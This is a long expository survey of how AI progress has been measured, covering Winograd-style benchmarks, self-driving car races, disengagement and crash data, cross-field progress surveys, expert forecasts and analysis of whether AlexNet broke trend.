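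GPT-3's score of 88.3% is evidence against that conclusion, since the model was given at most a few dozen examples. But its training text included some of the test questions, so part of that score may be due to memorization.

### Harder versions

Sakaguchi and colleagues built WinoGrande partly to remove shortcuts. Crowd workers wrote the questions, and other workers rejected any that were ambiguous or could be solved by word association. The team then used RoBERTa to convert each question into a list of numbers and trained simple classifiers to predict the answer from that list. They repeatedly discarded questions that the classifiers usually answered correctly, which cut the set from about 47,000 questions to 12,282.

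The filter caught patterns that people would easily miss. In one discarded pair of sentences, a monkey loved the balls and ignored the blocks because he found them "exciting" in one version and "dull" in the other. A program could find the answer by matching the positive word with the thing the monkey loved.

RoBERTa scored 79.1% on WinoGrande in 2019, compared with 94% for people. By 2021, a version of T5, another pretrained transformer, had reached 91.3%.

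WinoGrande also had flaws. Kocijan and colleagues found that over half of its filtered questions had lost their partner sentence, and that some were badly written or easy to solve by association. One question about square tablecloths and round tables gave away the answer.

Kocijan and colleagues, who include two organizers of the 2016 contest, concluded that programs had largely beaten the Winograd challenge, but that this didn't settle whether machines have common sense. In their view, the questions were natural for people and easy to score, but working out what pronouns refer to covers too little of everyday reasoning. They also noted that models able to choose the right answer often couldn't pick the right explanation for it. They were assessing the models of 2022, but their criticism of the test applies to later models too.

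Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *WinoWhat*, found that memorization had little effect on WinoGrande scores. But when they reworded the questions to put the missing name at the end, all ten models they tested did worse. The largest Llama 2 model fell from 78% to 70%.

This drop may overstate how much the models relied on the original wording, because the researchers also had to change the scoring. They scored each original question by the probability of the words after the name. The reworded questions ended with the name, so they used the probability of the name itself. Such details can affect scores more than the rewording. The largest Gemma 2 model scored 66% on the original questions in their test, although its developers had reported 83.7%.

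## Self-driving cars from the DARPA races to disengagement reports

In 2004 the best vehicle in a US government race for driverless cars covered 7.4 of 142 miles. By June 2026 Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, had driven 271 million miles on city streets with nobody at the wheel, and had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. No single benchmark covers the whole period. The early evidence comes from three races and the latest from crash rates. For most of the years between, the main public record was the companies' own yearly count of how often people took over from the cars, which is a poor measure of safety.

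### The three DARPA races

DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in under 10 hours. Congress wanted a third of the military's ground vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. The rules banned remote control (Route Fifty, *Robot racers*, 2004), but a manned vehicle followed each entry and could stop it in an emergency.

Over 100 teams applied, according to *DARPA Grand Challenge*, and 15 vehicles lined up to race on March 13, 2004. AFCEA reports that only eight got past the starting gate. Carnegie Mellon's Red Team went farthest, at 7.4 miles, followed by SciAutonics II at 6.7 and Digital Auto Drive at 6.

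DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race on October 8, 2005, over 132 miles. This time five of the 23 finalists finished, four of them within 10 hours. Stanford's Stanley, a modified Volkswagen, won in just under seven hours at an average of 19.1 miles per hour (Vision Systems Design, *Stanford's Stanley wins DARPA Grand Challenge*).

In the 19 months between the races, teams improved their software and tested a lot in the desert, but their hardware changed little. Stanley used off-the-shelf computers and sensors, according to Route Fifty's *Stanford grabs DARPA Grand Challenge purse* (2005). DARPA gave every team the route as a list of GPS points shortly before the start, so the car mainly had to stay on the track and avoid obstacles. Laser scanners on Stanley's roof measured the ground ahead, but when the car bounced, flat ground could look like an obstacle. So the Stanford team had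 a person drive the car, treated the ground it covered as safe, and adjusted the software until it rarely reported obstacles there.

The lasers' range was too short for driving at high speed. Stanley's software recorded the color of ground that the lasers had measured as flat, then searched the camera image for similar ground farther away. If the road ahead appeared clear, the car could speed up.

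The third event, the Urban Challenge of November 2007, took place on a disused air base in Victorville, California. The cars had six hours to drive about 60 miles while obeying traffic laws, parking, merging and waiting their turn at intersections. They shared the roads with each other and with human drivers. Eleven cars started and six finished, and Carnegie Mellon's Boss won. Most of the finishers carried Velodyne's new spinning sensor, which had 64 lasers. Velodyne's founder had led the Digital Auto Drive team in 2004.

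### Why finishing a course proves little

The best distance rose 18-fold from 2004 to 2005, but the length of the course capped the 2005 figure, so the failure rate is a better measure. Five of the 23 finalists in 2005 lasted 132 miles, which implies about one failure every 86 miles if all the cars had the same chance of failing in any given mile. The same calculation for 2007 gives roughly one failure every 100 miles.

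Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Mixed Messages on MaaS Market Readiness* estimates that an average American driver has a collision about once every 200,000 miles. A car can get stuck in the sand without hitting anything, so this figure isn't equivalent to how far cars drove in the DARPA races before getting stuck. But a car could win a DARPA race and still be a thousand times less reliable than city driving would require.

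The courses also left out much of what makes city driving difficult. The Urban Challenge had no pedestrians or traffic lights, and the teams received a digital map that included the stop signs. On an open road, the car also has to respond to whatever other people do.

### California's disengagement reports

California's legislature permitted testing on public roads in 2012, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued the first rules two years later. Every company with a testing permit had to report its miles and disengagements each year. A disengagement counted if the technology failed, or if safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. Claims Journal (2020) called these reports the US public's only standardized measure of the technology.

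The table gives miles driven per disengagement for Waymo and for Cruise, which General Motors owned. The earliest figures come from Harris's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, and those for 2017 to 2020 come from Crowe's *Waymo autonomous vehicles leave Apple in the dust* (2019) and *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (2021). Sources for the later figures include IDTechEx's *California DMV Disengagement Stats Are In* (2022), The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024), and Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*.

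| Reporting year | Waymo | Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | About 1,250 | Under 2 (June) |
| 2016 | 5,128 | Over 330 (September) |
| 2017 | 5,596 | 1,254 |
| 2018 | 11,017 | 5,205 |
| 2019 | 13,219 | 12,221 |
| 2020 | 29,945 | 28,520 |
| 2021 | About 8,000 | 41,700 |
| 2022 | About 17,000 | About 96,000 |
| 2023 | 17,311 | No disengagements in 583,624 miles |
| 2024 | Below 19,234 | – |
| 2025 | 19,234 | – |

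Waymo's miles per disengagement doubled about every 13 months up to 2020, which looks like one of the steepest trends in AI. The figure then fell by almost three quarters in a single year. IDTechEx suspects that Waymo's expanded testing in San Francisco caused the drop, while Waymo, according to TechYes, blamed the introduction of a new vehicle. Either change could have lowered the figure without the software getting worse.

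Small counts add some noise to miles per disengagement. Waymo had 21 disengagements in 2020 and Cruise had 27, so Waymo's rate could be between about 20,000 and 48,000 miles per disengagement given chance variation, and the two companies' rates were statistically indistinguishable. AutoX had the best rate of 2021, at 50,100 miles, based on a single disengagement.

Cruise's perfect disengagement record in 2023 is the best argument against the measure. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car stopped, then dragged her 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise lost its permit to operate without a driver and never got it back. The crash didn't affect Cruise's figure, which covered only testing with a safety driver.

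### How the figure can move when the car stays the same

A hypothetical car runs software that never changes. It needs a person to take over once every 20,000 miles in the suburbs and once every 4,000 miles in the city, and its developer tests it for a million miles a year.

| Roads | Safety drivers | What the company reports | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All suburban | Take over only when necessary | Every takeover | 50 | 20,000 |
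| Half in the city | Take over only when necessary | Every takeover | 150 | 6,667 |
| Half in the city | Also take over 150 times as a precaution | Every takeover | 300 | 3,333 |
| Half in the city | Also take over 150 times as a precaution | Only the necessary ones | 150 | 6,667 |

The same car can look six times better or worse in disengagement reports. Results depended partly on where a company tested and which disengagements it reported. Cruise tested mostly in San Francisco, where its co-founder Kyle Vogt thought a minute of testing was worth about an hour in the suburbs. Waymo's drivers took over many thousands of times a year, Harris explains, but the company used simulations to work out what the car would have done otherwise and reported only the cases in which it would have done something unsafe. For 2016 it reported 124, nine of which would have ended in a collision. Bosch reported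 over 1,400 disengagements in 983 miles that year, but nobody took this to mean that Waymo's cars were thousands of times safer.

The California DMV has described its disengagement reporting rule in two different ways. Waymo's 2016 report quotes the DMV as saying that the definition was meant to keep companies from reporting "each common or routine disengagement". But the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, written for new rules in 2026, describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation, including routine ones.

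The record also left out much of the driving by the most advanced cars. Companies didn't have to report disengagements for cars operating under a deployment permit, which allows a commercial service. As Waymo's service grew, its testing increasingly involved new vehicles, software and places. Its nearly flat figures since 2022 are therefore a poor measure of whether the service was improving.

### The forecasts for 2020

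When California's testing law was signed in 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2016, Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for ride-hailing services by 2021. According to The Verge Today, Cruise planned a large-scale robotaxi service by the end of 2019. In April 2019, Elon Musk expected over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, said it might take decades for autonomous cars to become ubiquitous.

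Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area. It expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. Ford's self-driving partner, Argo AI, closed in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024. Tesla began carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the car. The forecasters were roughly right about when the first driverless service would open, but they greatly overestimated how quickly it would spread.

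### The long tail

A major reason for the delay is what engineers call the long tail, the huge number of situations that are each very rare but together fairly common. Better object detection in camera images, for example, helps a car recognize a traffic cone, but doesn't help it decide what to do when someone puts one on its hood.

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of situation that a car can't handle, and each comes up once in 10 million miles. The car will run into one of them every 10,000 miles on average. In a million miles of testing, it will encounter only about 95 of the kinds. If engineers fix all 95, the average distance between failures rises only to about 11,000 miles. By contrast, a desert-race car that failed every 86 miles would give its engineers something to fix after almost every long drive.

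Some real situations would have been hard to plan for. In 2023, activists in San Francisco discovered that a traffic cone on the hood would immobilize a driverless car (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). In December 2025, a power failure in the city knocked out traffic signals, and Waymo cars stopped in the road. They eventually finished their trips, and Waymo later updated the software. Cars running the same software can all get stuck at once, unlike human drivers, who make their mistakes separately.

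### Crash rates without a driver

Once cars had driven millions of miles without anyone at the wheel, researchers could compare their crashes directly with those of human drivers. The table gives crashes per million miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers the period to October 2023. Waymo's own safety page has data through June 2026. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers 2021 to 2024.

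| Study | Driverless miles | Type of crash | Waymo | Humans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 7.14 million | Any injury | 0.41 | 2.80 | −85% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| IIHS | About 50 million | Serious enough to report to police | About 1.3 | About 4 | −68% |

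Comparing Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers is hard because companies must report far more minor crashes than ordinary drivers do. Waymo's researchers calculate the human rate from police records and estimated miles driven in the same counties, excluding freeways. They give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, since dense districts have more crashes. For injury crashes, they also raise the human rate to account for the 32% that people don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, Waymo's injury-crash rate would be about 74% below the human rate, rather than 82%.

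IIHS researchers instead read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% qualified, including 64 in which a Waymo car was driving without a human. Those judgments are subjective, but IIHS notes that people fail to report around half of all crashes, so comparing these crashes with police records probably makes human drivers look better than they are. Allowing for chance, the 68% reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%.

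Both sources find a large advantage overall, but its size depends on the method. They differ most on Austin, where Waymo found 84% fewer injury crashes and IIHS found 4% more reportable crashes of all kinds, though from a relatively small sample. In San Francisco, Waymo found 90% fewer injury crashes and IIHS found 35% fewer reportable ones. Part of the gap comes from the type of crash counted, since IIHS also found a larger reduction in injury crashes (81%) than in crashes overall. Waymo's weighting toward busy districts raises the human benchmark, which probably explains some of the rest.

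The sample of the most serious crashes is still small. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected of human drivers, a reduction of at least 85% even allowing for chance. The evidence from a single city can be much weaker. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reports that Waymo had no serious crashes in Atlanta over 5.4 million miles, in which average drivers would have had 1.2. An average driver would have a 30% chance of having no serious crashes over that distance.

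Deaths alone are too rare for a firm comparison with human drivers. Americans have a little over one traffic death per 100 million miles driven, so a self-driving fleet would need to drive nearly 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower.

The human benchmark is also open to dispute, because it is an average that includes drunk and exhausted drivers and old cars without modern safety features. Waymo argues that this is the right comparison for measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. That is reasonable, but the results then don't show whether the cars are safer than a careful driver in a new car. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for time of day, and none of the cities has much snow.

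The kinds of crashes offer some evidence that the cars drive better. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The counts ignore fault, and a car can do less to avoid being hit from behind. But the car that is hit can still be at fault. Federal regulators investigated Cruise after complaints that its cars braked too hard and caused rear-end collisions.

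### Driverless service in 2026

By June 2026 Waymo was driving over 4 million miles a week. Its safety data cover Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. By September 2025 it was providing over a million passenger trips a month in California alone. Its cars drive without human supervision, but only in approved areas and conditions, and no car can yet drive itself everywhere.

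California dropped disengagement reports from its rules on April 28, 2026. The DMV concluded that they had not provided meaningful insight into safety. The final full set, which the DMV announced in February in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), covers the year to November 2025.

Under the new rules, which the state is phasing in, companies must report system failures and how often a driverless car gets stuck in traffic and needs a person to move it. These requirements cover commercial services as well as tests, so the official record will now include events like the 2025 blackout. Companies must also report hard braking on faster roads, but only for test cars.

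Crash rates can't be calculated unless companies also report their total miles. IIHS could calculate one only for Waymo, because no other company volunteered its driverless mileage. IIHS president David Harkey warned that the federal reporting system still isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

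## Surveys that compiled progress across many fields

Most of the records described so far compare systems within one field. Starting in 2013, a few researchers gathered records from many fields to find out how fast AI was improving and what that implied about its future. Katja Grace made the first large collection and found mostly smooth progress, with better algorithms contributing 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. Later collections reused much of the same data. Forecasts from those years had mixed results. In 2016, experts were close on machine translation, but they expected laundry-folding robots too early and contest mathematics about 25 years too late.

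### Why Grace collected the data

Grace wrote her report as a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI was interested in a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design still better ones. Since a machine mind would be software, Grace reasoned that it might improve about as quickly as other algorithms do. If algorithms reliably become twice as good in half a year to five years, an intelligence explosion might take about as long. She thought it could go faster, because superhuman AIs would be more productive researchers and would attract more investment.

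She also wanted to know how smooth progress was, because one group can get far ahead of the others more easily when algorithms improve in big jumps than when they improve through steady tinkering. She called the report a collection of first glances and kept the analysis light.

| Field | Grace's estimate | Main source of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (SAT) | 5–15% less solving time a year | Contests from 2007 to 2011 |
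| Chess | About 50 Elo points a year, roughly half from hardware | Rating lists |
| Go | About one stone a year, roughly half from hardware | Server ranks and handicap matches |
| Factoring large numbers | 5.5 more digits a year, hardware's share unclear | Published records |
| Physics simulations | About half from hardware | A 2004 report arguing for large-scale simulation |
| Integer programming | Speed doubles every year on fixed hardware | A solver developer's tests |
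| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy | Government tests and contests |

### The SAT contests

Grace's most detailed data came from contests for SAT solvers, programs that look for values that make a logical formula true. The organizers published the time each program took on each problem and used the same type of computer in 2007 and 2009. Grace found 189 industrial and handwritten problems that appeared in two consecutive contests and that some program had solved, and she compared the best times.

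The times ranged from under a thousandth of a second to thousands of seconds, so a total would have depended almost entirely on the slowest problems. Grace instead divided each problem's later time by its earlier time and averaged the ratios. Suppose three problems took 1, 10 and 1,000 seconds in one contest, and 1, 5 and 300 seconds in the next. The total fell by 70%, but the ratios are 1, 0.5 and 0.3, so the average reduction is 40%.

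By this measure, problems took 35% less time after two years, or 19% less a year. The annual reduction was 13% between the first two contests and 36% between the next two, when the computers also changed slightly. On randomly generated puzzles, times fell by 12% a year for the quicker puzzles and 29% a year for the slower ones.

The 5% to 15% in Grace's summary is lower than most of these figures, and the difference matters for her main conclusion. If hardware speed doubles every two years, an algorithm that needs 10% less time each year adds about 30% as many doublings as hardware does. An algorithm that needs 19% less time adds about 60% as many, which fits her overall range of 50% to 100%, while 30% does not.

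The average also hides a lot of variation. Some problems took almost as long as before, others took a tiny fraction of the time, and a few took two to ten times longer. Harder problems improved more:

| Best time in the earlier contest | Reduction in time per year |
|---|---|
| Under 1 second | 9% |
| 1 to 100 seconds | 14% |
| Over 100 seconds | 24% |

Grace interprets this to mean that progress on any one problem tends to slow down as the problem gets easier. Chance probably explains part of the pattern, because a problem that took unusually long in one contest tends to take less time in the next.

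### Factoring, simulations and solvers

Factoring a large number means finding the smaller numbers that multiply to give it. The record grew from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 digits by the time of Grace's survey, which gives her figure of 5.5 digits a year. Her summary calls this the rate over two decades, but she calculated it over nearly four. The computation used to set a record also grew about 10,000-fold after 1990, so the trend doesn't show how much the algorithms had improved. In 2020 a team factored a 250-digit number, which implies growth of less than 3 digits a year since the period Grace covered.

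The physics figures are the weakest because the people who compiled them wanted support for large-scale simulation, and Grace thought they had probably chosen examples to show off progress. In one example, faster computers sped up simulations of magnetic materials 1,000-fold from 1970 to 1995, and better theory and algorithms added another factor of 10 million.

For integer programming, Grace used tests by Robert Bixby, who ran successive releases of his solver, CPLEX, on 1,852 problems. Hernandez and Brown later reanalyzed the same tests, so the two studies are not independent evidence of yearly doubling. A staff-scheduling benchmark, which had not attracted attention for its speedups, improved much less regularly.

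Even so, the range of 50% to 100% has held up fairly well. Koch and colleagues later re-ran old solvers, and their results imply that algorithms contributed about 70% as many doublings as hardware in linear programming and about 130% as many in mixed-integer programming.

### Grace's own warnings

Grace warned about hindsight and easily measured tasks, and also noted that the existence of a benchmark can bias the sample. She therefore recommended treating many of her estimates as optimistic. A commenter on MIRI's announcement of her report guessed that she chose the six fields mainly because their data were easiest to get.

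She also had little information on how much work went into the progress. US military spending on biometrics, for instance, rose from $377 million to $770 million a year between 2007 and 2011, so some of the improvement in face recognition over that period may reflect a larger effort.

Grace looked for evidence that sharing code speeds up a field, but didn't find much. Robert Houdart, who wrote the leading chess engine of the time, said much of its strength came from two open-source engines. But the rating lists showed a jump in 2008 and then no progress she could credit to sharing.

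### The EFF notebook

In June 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, began a broader collection of measurements of AI progress. Peter Eckersley, who created it with Yomna Nasser, wrote in *EFF Launches New AI Progress Measurement Project* that they wanted to find the "ratio of hype to real progress". EFF also wanted to know which kinds of AI already needed legal, political or safety work.

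The result was an online notebook that anyone could add to. It divided AI into problems, such as image recognition, and listed one or more benchmarks with dated scores for each. Eckersley and Nasser also listed abilities that had no good benchmark yet, and labeled some tasks as ones that no human or organization could do.

Their comments show what looked hard in 2017. They called writing programs from ordinary-language descriptions "a very unsolved problem", and language models now do this routinely. They also proposed a test of generality, in which a single system must solve all the other problems in the notebook that have been solved. General-purpose models have come much closer to passing it, although specialized agents still play Atari games better.

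EFF stopped updating the notebook after 2017. The note at the top of Eckersley and Nasser's *Measuring the Progress of AI Research (Archived)* (2017) gives no reason, but a shortage of people is a likely one. In *AI metrics*, they wrote that there were "a tiny number of us" and hoped that a self-sustaining community would take over. They also said they had not carefully checked the dates of their first 100 or so scores. Eckersley became research director at the Partnership on AI (2018) in September 2018, months after the updates had stopped.

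Such collections are hard to maintain even with more resources. AI Impacts' *AI performance trends* refers readers to two sources of benchmark data, the EFF notebook and the website Papers with Code. Meta ran Papers with Code until July 2025, when it shut the site down with 9,327 benchmark rankings, according to *Papers with Code* (2026) by Codesota, which hopes to replace it.

### The AI Index and AI Impacts

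The AI Index began at Stanford in November 2017. Yoav Shoham, the computer scientist who conceived it, told Stanford News (2017) that people discussing AI were "flying blind" without better data. The index focused less on benchmarks than the EFF notebook did, and also counted academic papers, course enrollments, startups, job openings and media mentions.

Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) separates the volume of activity in AI from technical performance. The distinction matters because the number of startups or conference attendees can grow rapidly without any improvement in the systems. The report also lists areas where AI was approaching or exceeding human performance, discusses why such comparisons are difficult, and includes comments from experts. Unlike the EFF notebook, the AI Index has continued, with new editions in most years.

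AI Impacts, which Grace founded with Paul Christiano, studied fewer cases in more depth. For example, it estimated how long programs took to improve from the level of a human beginner to that of the best players, and looked for sudden breaks in long-running trends.

These collections overlap too much to count as independent evidence. Eckersley and Nasser merged Grace's data into their notebook, along with the Swedish chess ratings, Sarah Constantin's *Performance Trends in AI*, and a list by Miles Brundage and Jack Clark. Clark then joined the AI Index's steering committee. Grace and AI Impacts both used the Swedish ratings, so their agreement that chess progress was fairly steady is based partly on the same games.

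Grace's estimate of 50% to 100% was repeated in the same way. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) gives it "with low confidence" and says that AI Impacts had not recently examined the question carefully. The two sources therefore provide only one independent estimate.

### Davis's plateaus

In the email that Grace reproduces, Ernest Davis explained why he expected most vision and language software to level off below human ability. He said that early gains come quickly, huge amounts of data and careful tuning add a little more, and then "things get really tough".

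His example was a machine translation researcher who had raised a BLEU score from 35 to 37. Davis wasn't impressed, but a colleague who specialized in language processing told him that two points were really hard to get.

By 2026, the expectation of lasting plateaus had clearly proved wrong for telephone speech recognition, news translation, image classification and the Winograd questions, where the best systems approached or exceeded human scores. Davis had allowed for exceptions, citing Geoffrey Hinton's then-recent success in image recognition as a startling improvement.

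His description of how progress with a single method slows was much better. Progress in phrase-based translation and hand-designed object detectors did slow roughly as he described. But researchers then replaced those methods, and the slowdown did not indicate how much the next method would add.

### Would advanced AI arrive suddenly?

MIRI wanted Grace's data because of a long-running disagreement between its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. In a 2008 debate, Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to improve its own design could go from modest ability to far beyond human level very quickly, perhaps within weeks, and leave every competitor behind. He pointed to human evolution, in which fairly small changes to an ape's brain produced enormous new abilities.

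Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements by different groups. He thought these groups would copy and buy from one another, so no single project would get very far ahead. He saw an early draft of Grace's report and discussed one of its findings on his blog.

The smooth averages in her data fit Hanson's view better. The rough balance between hardware and algorithms may also support him. Faster computers let researchers test more ideas, and if better algorithms depend on this, an AI that rewrote its own code on fixed hardware might soon run short of improvements. But the SAT results give Yudkowsky some support, because gains on particular problems were very large even though the average improved smoothly.

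Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about AlphaGo Zero. In October 2017 Yudkowsky took it as evidence for his side, because a fairly simple system had passed the best human play within days without learning from human games or borrowing parts from many other teams. Hanson replied that success in one game with exact rules is weak evidence about systems that have to do many different things. His point is strong, because AlphaGo Zero could practice against itself endlessly with a clear winner every time, and most work doesn't allow that.

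Christiano, who had advised Grace on her report, made the best-known case for gradual change in a February 2018 essay. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the economy, someone will build one that is slightly worse. Because even the worse version would be very valuable, many people will try to build it and will use it, so the economy will already be growing unusually fast when the better version arrives. As a test of this view, he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

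He considered evolution a poor guide because it did not select apes for skill with technology, while AI developers aim directly at useful abilities. He expected jumps mainly where few people had tried before. Computer Go before AlphaGo fits that exception fairly well.

Neither side has won the argument. World output normally takes 20 years or more to double, and by 2026 it hadn't come close to doubling in four years, so Christiano's test is still open. Progress on benchmarks looks gradual on the whole. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, much as chess websites rate both puzzles and players. Estimated ability rose in a straight line over time.

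A straight line on such a scale is only moderate evidence of steady progress. *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem* warns that most benchmark scores can rank models but can't show whether progress is slowing or jumping, because one point on the scale doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of anything. Grace made a similar argument about percentages in 2013.

Scales with a natural unit have other problems. The research group METR rates models by how long a person would need for the tasks they can complete. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, scored above the earlier trend, but Understanding AI points out that its confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. With a range that wide, the result could be either a sharp acceleration or no change.

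### The 2016 expert survey

In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences when AI would be able to do various tasks. About a fifth, 352 people, replied. The table gives the median year by which they thought AI was as likely as not to be able to do each task.

| Task | Forecast | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store worker | 2022 | Too early: robots were still much slower in 2022 |
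| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | About right: that year WMT's raters put professional translators outside the top group for 4 of 11 language pairs |
| Beat professional testers on all Atari games | 2025 | Too late: Agent57 beat the tester on the standard 57 in 2020 |
| Write a high-school essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | Too late: in a 2023 study, teachers graded GPT-4's essays above students' essays |
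| Drive a truck | 2027 | Not yet due: Aurora began driverless freight runs in Texas in 2025, on limited routes |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | Far too late: in 2025 DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 problems, on which the best student scored 90 |

The forecasts were most accurate where there was a long record of past results, as in translation, and least accurate on contest mathematics, where programs had made little progress by 2016. They were too optimistic about laundry, which requires skilled handling of soft objects as well as good decisions. But six tasks are too few to establish a pattern, and the dates for other forecasts, such as AI writing a bestselling book by 2049 and performing surgery by 2053, are still decades away.

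Answers to the survey's most general question show how loosely respondents held these views. Asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, respondents gave a 50% chance of it happening within 45 years, by 2061. Others were asked when every occupation could be automated and answered about 120 years. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date should not be so much later than the first. When Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers, the date for all tasks was earlier, at 2047.

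## Whether the curves broke from trend around 2012

An average over many fields, like Grace's, can look smooth even if each field speeds up abruptly at a different time. Deep learning clearly sped up progress in speech and image recognition between 2011 and 2014. Progress in Go had already sped up in 2006 for a different reason, translation and language understanding followed after 2014, and chess ratings show no lasting change around 2012. AlexNet's win in the 2012 ImageNet contest, the usual example of a sudden break, came about three to six years ahead of trend, but only two earlier contests define that trend.

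### Measuring a jump in years

A discontinuity is a single advance that exceeds the earlier trend, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an invented example. A record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new result of 800 adds 200 units, which is 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. As a formula:

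discontinuity = (new record − last record) / earlier gain per year − years since the last record

The calculation requires at least two earlier results, and researchers have to judge which past period to use as the trend. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it equals at least 10 years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it equals at least 100. It calls a discontinuity robust only if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new result departed from it.

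AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers 38 trends, mostly outside AI. Twenty of them had a jump equal to at least 10 years of progress at the previous rate, and 15 had one of at least 100 years. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy released per weight of explosive. AI Impacts looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so these proportions are too high for technology in general. Even so, neither image recognition nor chess had a jump of 10 years, though chess had a four-year jump in 2008.

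### The AlexNet calculation

ImageNet's winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% in 2012, when AlexNet won. The rate fell 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011, and 9.4 points the next year. At the earlier trend, a 9.4-point drop would have taken 3.9 years instead of one, so AlexNet was 2.9 years ahead of that trend.

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* considers percentage points a doubtful scale for error rates, so it also uses the logarithm of the error rate and its reciprocal:

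| Scale | Gain, 2010–2011 | Gain, 2011–2012 | Years of progress | Ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | About 3 years |
| Logarithm (base 2) of the error rate | 0.13 | 0.65 | 5.1 | About 4 years |
| 1 divided by the error rate | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 | About 6 years |

All three results are below 10 years, but they are sensitive to the 2011 winner's score because the earlier trend consists of a single yearly step. If that score had been 27.0% instead of 25.8%, AlexNet would have been about 8 years ahead in percentage points and over 10 years ahead on the logarithmic scale. If it had been 24.6%, AlexNet would have been about 1 year ahead in percentage points and 2 years ahead on the logarithmic scale. AI Impacts calls the shape of the curve before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous". The calculation rules out a jump on the scale of nuclear weapons, but it can't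 settle whether AlexNet was a moderate discontinuity.

The formula also misses lasting changes of pace because it measures only single jumps. Once AlexNet's result is included in the trend, the average gain since 2010 is 5.9 points a year, so the 2013 winner's gain of 4.7 points counts as slightly below trend. Technologies can undergo lasting changes of pace. Western Europe's total book production doubled about every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years after it.

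ImageNet progress looks like either a one-time jump or a lasting speedup, depending on how the gains are measured. In percentage points, AlexNet's gain is a single spike. As shares of the remaining errors, the yearly gains stayed well above the 2011 level through 2015, which looks like a lasting speedup. The shares are more informative here because error rates can't fall below zero, so percentage-point gains must eventually shrink.

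Object detection, which isn't among AI Impacts' cases, had a bigger jump than AlexNet's. R-CNN's gain of 13.3 points on the PASCAL VOC 2010 test puts it roughly 10 years ahead of trend, because the best score had been rising by 1.2 points a year. The 10-year figure is also uncertain, since progress was unusually slow in the three years before R-CNN.

### When each field sped up

| Field | When progress sped up | Main cause | Change in the record |
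|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 2006 | Monte Carlo tree search | Programs went from losing to trainee professionals with 9 stones to beating a top professional with 4 |
| Speech recognition | 2011–2012 | Deep networks | Telephone error rates fell 60% in about 15 years, then 61% in about 5 |
| Image classification | 2012 | Convolutional networks on graphics chips | The share of errors removed in a year rose from 9% to 36% |
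| Object detection | 2013–2014 | Features learned from ImageNet | The best score rose 13 points at once, after less than 4 in three years |
| Translation | 2014–2016 | Neural networks, soon with attention | Neural systems overtook phrase-based ones |
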